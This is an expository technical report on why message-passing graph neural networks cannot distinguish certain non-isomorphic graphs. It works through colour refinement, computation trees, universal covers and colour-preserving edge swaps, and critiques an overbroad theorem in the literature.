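# Local permutation invariance and the graphs that graph neural networks cannot tell apart

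## What does a graph neural network compute, and what is local permutation invariance?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, treating atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) also lists uses in social-network analysis, recommendation and reasoning over knowledge graphs, and fits more than 200 architectures into one equation.

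A standard GNN keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every node and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. The result does not depend on the order of the neighbours, a property called local permutation invariance. These networks are simple and need little computation, but they produce exactly the same output for some graphs with different structures. This happens for every setting of the network's weights, so training cannot prevent it.

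### Graphs, and when two of them are the same

For example, the three atoms of hydrogen cyanide (HCN) sit in a row, so its graph is a path with nodes H, C and N and edges H–C and C–N. This example ignores the difference between the two types of bond. A node's degree is its number of neighbours, so C has degree 2, and H and N have degree 1. Nodes usually also carry input data, called features. Here each node's feature is its atomic number, which is 1 for hydrogen, 6 for carbon and 7 for nitrogen.

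A computer has to store the nodes in some order, and the order means nothing. If hydrogen comes first, carbon second and nitrogen third, the edges are 1–2 and 2–3. If carbon comes first, they are 1–2 and 1–3. The lists differ but the molecule is the same. Mathematicians capture this with the notion of isomorphism: two graphs $X$ and $Y$ are isomorphic when some one-to-one matching $\pi$ of their nodes satisfies

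$$uv \in E(X) \iff \pi(u)\pi(v) \in E(Y),$$

where $E$ stands for the set of edges. For graphs with features, the matching must also pair nodes whose features agree. Hydrogen isocyanide, HNC, is a different compound with nitrogen in the middle. Without features, HCN and HNC are the same three-node path. With features they are not isomorphic, because the node of degree 2 is a carbon in one and a nitrogen in the other.

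Graph isomorphism testing is the task of deciding whether such a matching exists. Software such as Nauty has long made it easy in practice, according to *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026). Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) proved in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* that, even in the worst case, a deterministic algorithm needs at most $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps on graphs with $n$ nodes, improving on the earlier bound of $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all graphs.

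A GNN that ran in polynomial time and gave two graphs the same output exactly when they were isomorphic would be a polynomial-time isomorphism test. No such test is known, so some failures are expected. But the difficulty of the general problem does not explain why standard GNNs fail to distinguish some pairs of graphs with only six nodes.

### One layer, by hand

Write $x_v$ for the features of node $v$, $N(v)$ for the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(t)}$ for its vector after $t$ rounds of updating. Each round is one layer. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the scheme in a form close to this:

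$$h_v^{(0)} = x_v$$

$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\!\{\, h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, m_v^{(t)}\big)$$

$$h_G = \mathrm{READ}\big(\{\!\{\, h_v^{(T)} : v \in V \,\}\!\}\big)$$

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order does not. The second line is neighbourhood aggregation, also known as message passing, which combines the neighbours' vectors into one vector, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The third line merges the result with the node's own vector. After the last layer $T$, the readout in the fourth line combines all the node vectors into one vector, the graph's representation, which a final classifier uses to make its prediction. The readout is unnecessary for predictions about single nodes.

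A common choice for the third line is $h_v^{(t)} = \sigma(W_1 h_v^{(t-1)} + W_2 m_v^{(t)})$. Training adjusts the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as $\max(0, a)$. Every node in a layer uses the same functions and weights, so a trained network can run on a graph of three nodes or three thousand.

We now run one layer on hydrogen cyanide, with the sum as the aggregation and both weights set to 1. We take $\sigma$ to be $\max(0,a)$, which changes nothing here because all the values are positive.

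| Node | Own value | Neighbours' values | Sum | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 1, 7 | 8 | 14 |
| N | 7 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

If the readout is a sum, the molecule's representation is 7 + 14 + 13 = 34. For hydrogen isocyanide, the same layer produces 8 for H, 14 for N and 13 for C. These add up to 35, so one layer with untrained weights distinguishes the two molecules.

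The best-known architectures differ mostly in how they fill in the second and third lines. In the comparison by Navuluru and colleagues, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) sums the neighbours' vectors, adds $(1+\epsilon)$ times the node's own vector, and passes the total through a small neural network. The mean version of GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' vectors, so carbon's message in the example would be 4 instead of 8, then concatenates the average with the node's own vector and multiplies by the weights. The Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) treats each node as one of its own neighbours and scales each contribution by the degrees of the two nodes involved.

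Adding the neighbours' vectors directly can lose information. Carbon's neighbours add up to 8, and so would neighbours with values 2 and 6. A network can avoid this by transforming the vectors before adding them. Suppose it maps hydrogen to 1, carbon to 10 and nitrogen to 100. The sum at carbon is then 101, which identifies one hydrogen and one nitrogen. This encoding works as long as no node has ten or more neighbours of the same type. More generally, Jegelka reports a theorem that any function of a multiset of bounded size, with elements from a countable set, has the form $\phi_1\big(\sum_s \phi_2(s)\big)$ for some functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. So an aggregation step built around a sum can, with the right functions on either side, keep everything about the neighbours' vectors except their order. With real-valued features and continuous functions, $\phi_2$ must also output at least as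 many numbers as the largest neighbourhood has members.

### Relabelling the graph and shuffling a neighbourhood

Hydrogen cyanide has three atoms, and a file can list them in six orders. A molecule with twenty atoms has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. An ordinary neural network that read the graph as a plain table of numbers would treat these as different inputs and would have to learn from examples that they all deserve the same answer. A GNN gets this for free. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, the table with a 1 wherever an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and a 0 elsewhere, and let $X$ be the table of features, one row per node. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the nodes. The network's output $F$ then satisfies

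$$F(PAP^\top, PX) = F(A, X) \quad \text{for every } P.$$

This is global permutation invariance. The node vectors are equivariant, which means that when the order of the nodes changes, each vector moves with its node and keeps its value.

Local permutation invariance concerns one neighbourhood at a time. If node $v$ has $d$ neighbours with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_d$, then for every reordering $\pi$ of those neighbours

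$$\mathrm{AGG}(h_{\pi(1)}, \dots, h_{\pi(d)}) = \mathrm{AGG}(h_1, \dots, h_d).$$

Sum, mean and maximum all pass this test, but a rule such as "twice the first neighbour plus the second" does not. That rule gives 9 at the carbon atom if the file lists hydrogen first and 15 if it lists nitrogen first, so the prediction for the molecule could depend on the order of the atoms in the file.

Local permutation invariance is the usual way to guarantee global permutation invariance. Relabelling a graph changes the order of the neighbours at each node, which doesn't affect the aggregated vectors, and the order of the final node vectors, which doesn't affect an order-free readout. A sum also accepts any number of neighbours, and each edge contributes one vector to each of its two ends, so the work in a layer grows in proportion to the number of edges. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization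 and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, point out a theoretical advantage as well, which is that without local invariance their bound on the error of a trained network would depend on the worst possible ordering of the messages at each node.

Local permutation invariance is more restrictive than global permutation invariance. Any sensible function of a graph is globally invariant, since a molecule's boiling point cannot depend on how its atoms are numbered. Local invariance restricts how a network computes its answer. For example, two neighbours of a node may also be neighbours of each other, so that the three form a triangle. Relabelling the nodes doesn't change this, so a globally invariant function can count triangles. But the sum of the messages arriving at the node doesn't record whether its neighbours are connected, or which neighbour sent each message. Jegelka traces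 the major weaknesses of message-passing networks to this inability to identify a message's sender.

### The computation tree

More layers let information travel further. In the first layer, hydrogen's new value depended only on itself and carbon. In a second layer with the same weights, it becomes 7 + 14 = 21. Carbon's 14 includes nitrogen's initial 7, so nitrogen affects hydrogen from two steps away.

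Unrolling the updates shows exactly what a node's vector depends on. Start with the node itself as the root, attach its neighbours as children, attach their neighbours below them, and stop after as many levels as the network has layers. The result is the node's computation tree. For hydrogen and two layers it looks like this:

```
H
└── C
    ├── H
    └── N
```

The root H has one child, C, and C has two children, H and N. Information flows up from the bottom of the tree to the root. Hydrogen appears twice because it is a neighbour of its own neighbour. The tree contains a new entry each time a walk from the root reaches a node, and nothing in it marks two entries as the same node. For their error bounds, Garg and colleagues study a variant in which the third line of the scheme uses a node's original features $x_v$ instead of its latest vector. With weights of 1, hydrogen's value after two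 layers of that variant is 1 + 14 = 15, which is the sum of the tree's entries, 1 + 6 + 1 + 7.

If two nodes have the same computation tree, including features, they get the same vector whatever the weights, even if they belong to different graphs. Equal leaves feed equal values into the same functions, so the values one level up are also equal, and so on to the root. The readout receives only the node vectors, so two graphs in which the same trees occur equally often get the same representation, even if they are not isomorphic.

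### Two meanings of one phrase

Authors use "local permutation invariance" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Garg and colleagues use it for a helpful property of the aggregation step. The networks they analyse are invariant "locally in each neighborhood, and globally when aggregating the node embeddings", and their proof uses this invariance.

In *Two-level Graph Neural Network*, Ai, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead use the term "Local Permutation Invariance (LPI) problem" for the failure in which GNNs confuse graphs with different structures. They associate this failure with exchanging the endpoints of two edges.

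The second usage names an effect after its supposed cause, but local permutation invariance only partly explains the effect. Ai and colleagues credit Garg and colleagues with proving that all existing variants of GNN have limits caused by this property. Yet one of the variants in that work numbers each node's neighbours and processes them in order, so its aggregation is generally not permutation invariant. For some numberings, it still cannot separate graphs that differ in basic properties. A network that has the property can also distinguish some graphs, as the sum in the worked example does when it gives 34 for HCN and 35 for HNC.

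In this report, local permutation invariance means that the aggregation step gives the same result whatever the order of a node's neighbours. *Indistinguishable graphs* are non-isomorphic graphs that no standard GNN can tell apart. We can find them with colour refinement, a simple node-colouring procedure.

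## Why do some different graphs get the same representation?

The pairs of graphs that standard GNNs cannot tell apart are exactly those that colour refinement cannot tell apart. Colour refinement is a quick test for isomorphism that repeatedly recolours each node according to the colours of its neighbours. Weisfeiler and Leman published the idea in 1968, so many papers call it the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. It has no weights to train, which makes it much easier to analyse than a neural network.

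### Colour refinement, round by round

Every node starts with a colour that stands for its features. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same colour. In round $t$, the colour of node $v$ becomes

$$c_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\!\{\, c_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\big).$$

HASH is any rule that gives different inputs different colours, such as a lookup table that assigns a new colour to each new combination. A node's new colour therefore depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour.

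Two nodes with different colours stay different, because a node's old colour is part of the input to each update. Groups of equally coloured nodes can therefore only split, and once a round splits no group, no later round will. The grouping at that point is called the stable colouring, and a graph with $n$ nodes reaches it in fewer than $n$ rounds.

In a path of five nodes without features, the first round separates the two end nodes, which have one neighbour each, from the three inner nodes, which have two. The second round separates the middle node from the other two inner nodes, because both its neighbours are inner nodes while each of the others has an end node as a neighbour. The third round separates no more nodes.

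Comparing two graphs means running the procedure on both with the same lookup table and counting the nodes of each colour after every round. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic, but counts that always agree do not prove that the graphs are isomorphic.

Two graphs each have six nodes without features. The first is a six-cycle with the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. The second consists of two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. The two graphs are not isomorphic, since the first is connected and the second is not.

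| Round | Input to HASH at every node of the six-cycle | Input to HASH at every node of the two triangles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with neighbours A, A | A, with neighbours A, A | six nodes of colour B in each graph |
| 2 | B, with neighbours B, B | B, with neighbours B, B | six nodes of colour C in each graph |
| 3 | C, with neighbours C, C | C, with neighbours C, C | six nodes of colour D in each graph |

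The colour names change from round to round, but all six nodes in each graph always share one colour, so the colour counts never differ. The same is true of any two graphs with the same number of nodes if every node in both graphs has the same degree. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, use a ten-cycle and two five-cycles as their example.

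The degrees need not all be equal. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, gives a pair of real molecules, decalin and bicyclopentyl, which share the formula C₁₀H₁₈. The carbon atoms of decalin form two six-membered rings with one bond in common. Those of bicyclopentyl form two five-membered rings with a bond between them. Colour refinement finds the same groups in both:

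| Carbon atoms | Number in each molecule | Carbon neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | one junction, two near |
| Near the junction | 4 | one junction, one far |
| Far from the junction | 4 | one near, one far |

Including the hydrogen atoms changes nothing, because carbons in the same group carry the same number of hydrogens.

### Equal colours give equal vectors

If two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds, a GNN gives them the same vector after $t$ layers, whatever its weights and whether the nodes are in the same graph or different graphs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, independently proved this by a short induction.

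At $t = 0$ the claim is true because the starting colours stand for the features. Suppose it is true for $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. HASH gives different inputs different colours, so $u$ and $v$ already had the same colour after $t$ rounds, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption, equal colours at $t$ mean equal vectors at $t$, so $u$ and $v$ have equal vectors, and their neighbours have equal multisets of vectors. The aggregation step therefore returns the same message at both nodes, and the combining step returns the same new vector, so the claim is true for $t+1$.

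As with computation trees, two graphs with the same number of nodes of each colour after $T$ rounds get the same representation after $T$ layers. For example, if every node in the six-cycle and the two triangles starts with the value 1, and each layer adds a node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values, then every node has the value 3 after one layer and 9 after two. A sum readout then gives 54 for both graphs.

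The proof assumes only that every node applies the same functions and that the aggregation step receives nothing but a multiset. If two indistinguishable graphs belong to different classes, every standard GNN misclassifies at least one of them.

Colour refinement also limits some architectures whose aggregation uses more than the neighbours' vectors. A GCN divides by the degrees of both nodes, and a graph attention network weights each neighbour by a score. Sato points out that the messages can include these quantities. The attention score depends only on the two nodes' vectors, and colour refinement already records a node's degree after its first round. A GCN can therefore make some distinctions one round earlier than colour refinement, but it cannot separate anything that the stable colouring leaves together.

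The proof also matches each layer to a round of colour refinement, so a shallow network may miss differences that appear only in later rounds. Krebs and Verbitsky (2014), in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, constructed extreme examples of $n$-vertex graphs on which the colouring takes close to $n$ rounds to settle, but they also note that it settles within two rounds on almost all graphs.

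### When a network matches colour refinement

The induction gives an upper limit on a GNN's expressive power, meaning the set of graphs it can separate with some choice of weights. Xu and colleagues proved that a network reaches this limit if its aggregation, combining and readout functions are all injective (different inputs always give different outputs). Their proof uses the same induction to show that the colours and vectors correspond one to one at every layer, which is a stronger claim.

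Such functions exist, because the encoding that separated hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen earlier extends to any countable list of vectors. If every neighbourhood has fewer than $N$ members, we can replace the $k$-th vector on the list by the number $N^{-k}$ before adding. With $N = 10$, each neighbour of type 1 adds 0.1 to the sum and each neighbour of type 2 adds 0.01.

If a layer adds a node's own vector to the sum of its neighbours' vectors, a node of type 1 with one neighbour of type 2 gets 0.11, and so does a node of type 2 with one neighbour of type 1. GIN avoids this by multiplying the node's own vector by $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is irrational, two nodes of different types always get different values, because equal values would require $\epsilon$ times a non-zero rational number to be rational.

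Morris and colleagues showed that even the plain layer $\sigma(W_1 h_v + W_2 \sum_u h_u)$ can match colour refinement, given a suitable encoding of the features. Their construction keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, so one weight matrix can map each colour to a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Summing these vectors over a node's neighbours counts the neighbours of each colour, which is the information that a round of colour refinement uses. A second matrix, a constant shift and a sign function then turn the different rows of counts into linearly independent vectors for the next layer. If $\sigma$ is $\max(0,a)$ instead of the sign function, each round takes two layers.

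Whether a layer can separate two neighbourhoods can depend on how the node features are encoded and whether the layer adds a shift. Xu and colleagues proved that a layer which sums $\max(0, Wx)$ over the neighbours, with no shift, cannot separate {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} from {2, 3}. All the numbers are positive, so each row of $W$ either sends all of them to zero or multiplies all of them by the same factor. The results are equal because both neighbourhoods add up to 5. If 1, 2 and 3 each had their own coordinate, their encodings would be linearly independent and the plain sum would separate the two neighbourhoods.

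These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training finds them. They also assume that the features come from a countable set. For arbitrary real numbers, a single total is not enough, and *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) states that one aggregator per neighbour is needed. With two neighbours, for example, {1, 4} and {2, 3} both sum to 5. Their sums of squares differ, at 17 and 13, and the sum and sum of squares together identify any pair of numbers.

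### Why mean and maximum merge more

Mean and maximum are as indifferent to order as the sum, but they lose information that colour refinement uses. Give type a the vector (1, 0) and type b the vector (0, 1):

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| a, b, b | (1, 2) | (⅓, ⅔) | (1, 1) |
| a, a, b, b | (2, 2) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| a, a, a, b, b, b | (3, 3) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

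The sum separates all four neighbourhoods. The mean keeps only the proportions of each type, and the maximum keeps only which types occur. Navuluru and colleagues state in a lemma that no encoding of the neighbours' vectors makes the mean or the maximum injective.

The loss is greatest when nodes have no features. If every node starts with the same vector, the average of its neighbours is also that vector, however many neighbours it has, so all nodes in all graphs keep equal vectors at every layer. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving every node the same feature in two collections of Reddit discussion threads, where nodes are users and edges link users who replied to each other. Networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% on the collection with two classes and 20.0% on the one with five, the same as guessing would. GIN, which uses the sum, scored 92.4% and 57.5%. With node degrees as features,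 the mean network improved to 71.2% and 41.3%.

Averaging neighbors' features loses little information when those features rarely repeat. Xu and colleagues suggest this is why mean-based networks do well at tasks such as sorting articles by subject.

The readout can also lose information. Compare one triangle with two triangles, using the sum for aggregation. After one layer, every node in both graphs has the value 3. A sum readout gives 9 for one triangle and 18 for two, but a mean readout gives 3 for both. A mean readout cannot tell any graph from two copies of itself, whatever the weights. Colour refinement separates the two graphs at once because they have different numbers of nodes. They do not count as indistinguishable in the sense used here, since other standard GNNs separate them. Losing the size of a graph is not always harmful. Xu and colleagues used the mean readout on their social-network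 data because it gave better test accuracy.

### Other descriptions of the same pairs

Mathematicians have found several equivalent descriptions of what two graphs have in common when colour refinement cannot tell them apart. Running the procedure does not explain this.

A node's colour after $t$ rounds corresponds exactly to its computation tree with $t$ levels below the root. Two non-isomorphic graphs are therefore indistinguishable when the same trees occur equally often in both at every depth. For example, in the trees of both the six-cycle and the two triangles, each entry above the last level has two children, so all trees of the same depth are identical.

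Computation trees contain a lot of repetition because they include walks that step along an edge and straight back. Leaving out those walks gives a smaller tree, the universal cover, whose nodes are the remaining walks from a given node. In a triangle, these walks can go round clockwise or anticlockwise forever, so the universal cover is a path that is infinite in both directions. The six-cycle has the same universal cover. Krebs and Verbitsky show that cutting off the universal cover at depth $t$ gives the same information as $t$ rounds of colour refinement.

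A graph $H$ covers $G$ if some map from the nodes of $H$ onto the nodes of $G$ matches the neighbours of each node one to one with the neighbours of its image. For example, the six-cycle covers the triangle through the map that takes nodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 of the cycle to nodes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 of the triangle. The universal cover is called universal because it covers every other cover of the same graph.

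Bamberger (2022), in *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes*, restates Leighton's 1982 theorem that colour refinement fails to separate two connected graphs if and only if they have the same number of nodes and the same universal cover. A triangle and a six-cycle have the same universal cover, but colour refinement separates them because they have different numbers of nodes. Bamberger extends the theorem to disconnected graphs by grouping their connected components by universal cover. Colour refinement fails to separate two such graphs if and only if each group has the same total number of nodes in both graphs. It therefore cannot separate a six-cycle from two disjoint triangles, because all the components have the same universal cover and both graphs have six nodes.

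Because a tree is its own universal cover, the theorem implies that colour refinement separates any two non-isomorphic trees, so non-isomorphic graphs that it cannot separate always contain cycles. The theorem also gives a way to construct such graphs. We make $d$ copies of every node in a base graph and, for each original edge, join the copies of one end to the copies of the other in any one-to-one pairing. The resulting graphs all cover the base graph and have the same number of nodes, so colour refinement cannot separate any two of them. With a triangle and $d = 2$, pairing the copies straight across gives two triangles, and crossing the pairs on one edge gives the six-cycle. Bamberger used connected covers to build a dataset, GraphCovers, and none of the common GNN architectures tested could separate any two of its graphs.

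*Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (Dell, Grohe and Rattan, 2018) proves that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs if and only if every tree has equally many homomorphisms to both. A homomorphism from a graph $F$ to a graph $G$ sends each node of $F$ to a node of $G$ so that every edge lands on an edge. Several nodes of $F$ may land on the same node. For example, a path of three nodes has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 homomorphisms to the six-cycle and 24 to two disjoint triangles, because in both graphs the first node can go to any of six places and each later node to either neighbour of the one before. Similarly, a tree with $k$ nodes has $6 \times 2^{k-1}$ homomorphisms to each graph. The triangle, which is not a tree, has 12 homomorphisms to the two triangles and none to the six-cycle.

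The last description relaxes the definition of isomorphism. Two graphs with adjacency matrices $A$ and $B$ are isomorphic when some permutation matrix $X$ satisfies $AX = XB$. This matrix matches each node of one graph with one node of the other. A fractional isomorphism allows any non-negative entries in $X$, as long as each row and column adds up to 1, so a node can be matched in fractions with several others. Tinhofer proved that a fractional isomorphism exists exactly when colour refinement cannot separate the graphs. For our pair, we can set every entry of $X$ to 1/6. Each node has two neighbours, so every entry of both $AX$ and $XB$ is 2/6, and therefore $AX = XB$.

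### Is local permutation invariance the cause?

The induction proof uses local permutation invariance, since the aggregation step receives a multiset. This seems to support the name Ai and colleagues gave the failure, but a network can be locally permutation invariant and still distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles.

Suppose we mark node 1 in each graph by changing only its feature. After one round of colour refinement, both graphs still have the same counts: the marked node, its two neighbours, and three others. The counts differ after the second round, because in the triangle the marked node's two neighbours are connected to each other, while in the six-cycle each is connected to one of the three other nodes. A GIN with suitable weights would therefore separate the graphs after two layers, while still aggregating with an ordinary sum.

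To mark a node without favouring a particular numbering, Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, run the network once for every possible choice of node and combine the results without regard to order. Every step of this method ignores order, and it separates graphs that standard GNNs cannot.

The mark supplies a way to recognise a node when it turns up twice. The computation trees of node 1, with the node numbers left in, make this visible:

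```
Six-cycle          Two triangles

1                  1
├── 2              ├── 2
│   ├── 1          │   ├── 1
│   └── 3          │   └── 3
└── 6              └── 3
    ├── 1              ├── 1
    └── 5              └── 2
```

In the triangle, nodes 2 and 3 each appear on both branches. In the six-cycle, the branches share only the root. The trees are identical without the node numbers, and a standard GNN computes its vectors from these unnumbered trees. So the vectors don't encode whether two entries in a tree are the same node.

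A function that ignores node order across the whole graph can still, in principle, separate all non-isomorphic graphs. Dell and colleagues recall a theorem of Lovász that two graphs are isomorphic if and only if every graph $F$, not just every tree, has equally many homomorphisms to both. These counts do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Nobody knows how to compute all of them efficiently, but counting triangles is enough to separate our pair.

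Research on computer networks points to the same explanation. Krebs and Verbitsky describe identical processors that run the same program and exchange messages only with their neighbours. Even with unlimited computing power, two processors cannot reach different states as long as their universal covers agree to the depth that messages have travelled. They are limited by having no identities and communicating only locally, so the processors in a ring can never elect a leader.

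In a standard GNN, a node's vector does not record which of several nodes of the same colour an edge leads to. Replacing edges 3–4 and 6–1 of a six-cycle with 3–1 and 6–4 can therefore produce two triangles without changing any node's vector. Giving every node a unique identifier removes this limit while keeping the aggregation independent of neighbour order, although Papp and Wattenhofer note that the output may then depend on which node received which identifier. Numbering only each node's neighbours does not always help, as Garg and colleagues' analysis of such a variant shows.

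## When does swapping two edges leave every representation unchanged?

A single edge swap turns the two triangles into the six-cycle. Removing the edges 3–1 and 6–4 from the triangles 1–2–3 and 4–5–6 leaves two paths, and adding 3–4 and 6–1 joins them into the cycle 1–2–3–4–5–6. In general, an edge swap removes two edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, whose ends are four different nodes, and adds $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. Each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another, so every node keeps its degree.

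Edge swaps are much older than neural networks. *Making multigraphs simple by a sequence of double edge swaps* (2019) credits the mathematician Petersen with introducing them and lists several other names, including degree-preserving rewiring and checkerboard swap. Network scientists use them to build random networks for comparison, as *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) explains. In 1979, for example, the ecologists Connor and Simberloff argued that a pattern in how bird species share islands means little until someone compares it with random assignments that keep the number of species on each island and the number of islands for each species. In machine learning, however, "rewiring" often means changing the edges of the input graphs so that a neural network performs better on them.

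The four endpoints can also join the other way, as $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$. According to *Recent Advances in Scalable Network Generation* (Penschuck, Brandes and colleagues, 2020), programs that randomise networks choose between the two reconnections with equal probability. They reject the swap if it would join a node to itself or put a second edge between two nodes.

### From decalin to bicyclopentyl

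A single swap also connects the two molecules that colour refinement could not separate. In the carbon skeleton of decalin, two junction carbons, P and Q, share a bond, and two chains of four carbons run between them:

```
2 ── 1 ── P ── 8 ── 7
│         │         │
3 ── 4 ── Q ── 5 ── 6
```

The middle bonds of the two chains are 2–3 and 6–7. Replacing them with 2–7 and 3–6 closes the upper row into a ring of five carbons and the lower row into another, with the bond P–Q still between them:

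```
┌───────────────────┐
2 ── 1 ── P ── 8 ── 7
          │
3 ── 4 ── Q ── 5 ── 6
└───────────────────┘
```

Replacing decalin's 2–3 and 6–7 bonds with 2–7 and 3–6 gives bicyclopentyl. Carbons 2, 3, 6 and 7 are the ones farthest from the ring junctions and share a colour, so each has exchanged one neighbour of that colour for another. Reconnecting them as 2–6 and 3–7 instead gives decalin again, with its atoms in a different order.

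### The condition and its proof

A swap is colour-preserving if $a$ has the same colour as $c$, and $b$ has the same colour as $d$. The two removed edges and the two added edges form a ring $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$, whose opposite corners must have the same colour.

For a network of $L$ layers, the colours only need to agree after $L-1$ rounds of colour refinement on the original graph. Every node then has the same colour before and after the swap in every round from 0 to $L$, so a standard GNN gives it the same vector in each layer, whatever the weights. Stamm, Scholkemper and colleagues (2022) prove this by induction on the number of rounds in *Neighborhood Structure Configuration Models*.

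The swap does not touch the features, so all the starting colours agree. Now suppose that every node has the same colour in both graphs after $t$ rounds, where $t$ is at most $L-1$. Only four nodes have new neighbours:

| Node | Neighbour lost | Neighbour gained |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | $d$ |
| $c$ | $d$ | $b$ |
| $b$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| $d$ | $c$ | $a$ |

Nodes $b$ and $d$ have the same colour after $L-1$ rounds. Colours never merge once they have split, so $b$ and $d$ also had the same colour after $t$ rounds. The swap therefore replaces one neighbour of $a$ with another of the same colour, and the multiset of colours around $a$ does not change. The same is true of the other three nodes in the table, and all remaining nodes keep their neighbours. Every node has the same input to HASH as in the original graph, so the colours agree after $t+1$ rounds too. The argument works up to $t = L-1$,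 so the colours agree after $L$ rounds.

If the colours agree in the stable colouring, the swap leaves every representation unchanged, however many layers the network has. This holds for every possible swap in the two triangles, because all six nodes have the same colour.

The condition is also necessary if every node is to keep its vector. Suppose that $b$ and $d$ have different colours after $L-1$ rounds. Either some node has already changed colour by then, or $a$ has lost a neighbour of one colour and gained a neighbour of another, so its own colour changes in the next round. The same argument applies to $a$ and $c$. When a node's colour changes, some network will change its output, though not every network has to. Pluska and Malhotra (2025), in *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs*, state this for networks with as many layers as there are rounds. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph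 Neural Networks* (2025) recalls a theorem by Grohe that goes a little further: for every $n$, a single GNN separates all nodes with different stable colours, in every graph with at most $n$ nodes and 0/1 features.

A swap leaves every node vector unchanged, for every choice of weights and any number of layers, if and only if it preserves the stable colours. This also settles how the failure affects predictions about single nodes, a question that Ai and colleagues left for later work. After a colour-preserving swap, each node has the same vector as before, so the network makes the same prediction for it, even if the node is now in a ring of a different size.

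The count of $L-1$ rounds applies when aggregation receives only the neighbours' vectors. A GCN also uses the neighbours' degrees, so the colours have to agree after $L$ rounds. The same correction applies when the input features include the degrees, a common practice that Sato follows for graphs without features of their own.

### Swaps that give back the same graph

A swap can produce a graph with the same structure as the original. Swapping two edges in a five-cycle always gives another five-cycle. Every node still has two neighbours, so the result consists of cycles, and five nodes are too few for two cycles.

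A six-cycle has nine pairs of edges with no node in common, and each pair can be reconnected in two ways, which makes 18 possible swaps. Three of them produce two triangles, nine produce another six-cycle that visits the nodes in a different order, and six would duplicate an existing edge. So even in the standard example, nine of the 12 valid swaps only relabel the nodes.

If a swap produces an isomorphic graph, the graph's representation stays the same even if the swap doesn't preserve the colours. For example, replacing edges 1–2 and 3–4 in the path 1–2–3–4–5 with 1–3 and 2–4 gives the path 1–3–2–4–5. Node 2 is now in the middle and node 3 is next to an end, so their vectors trade places, and a readout that ignores node order returns the same result. Preserving the colours is therefore necessary and sufficient to keep every node's vector unchanged, but only sufficient for the representation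 of the whole graph.

### A theorem that claims too much

Ai and colleagues make a much broader claim, that no GNN of the standard form can distinguish a pair of permutation non-isomorphic graphs (Theorem 2). They define these as two non-isomorphic graphs that have the same nodes and features and differ only in the endpoints of two edges, with no condition on colours.

The definition requires $N(v) = N(v')$ for every node $v$ and its counterpart $v'$. If $N$ is the set of neighbours, as it is elsewhere in the paper, this condition is too strong, because two graphs in which every node has the same neighbours have the same edges, so no pair of graphs would satisfy the definition. The proof uses the condition only to conclude that the first aggregation step gives the same result at $v$ and $v'$. For that, it is enough that the neighbours of each node have the same multiset of input features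 in both graphs, and the theorem is not vacuous under this reading.

On this reading, the proof is correct for the first layer. Equal features around a node give equal messages, so every node has the same vector in both graphs after one layer. Ai and colleagues then extend the result to all layers "by mathematical induction", and this step fails. The second layer aggregates the vectors from the first layer, and node $a$ has exchanged $b$ for $d$. These two nodes started with the same features, but their vectors after one layer depend on their own neighbours, which the definition does not require to be alike. The induction works only if $b$ and $d$ have equal vectors after every layer, which is the colour condition.

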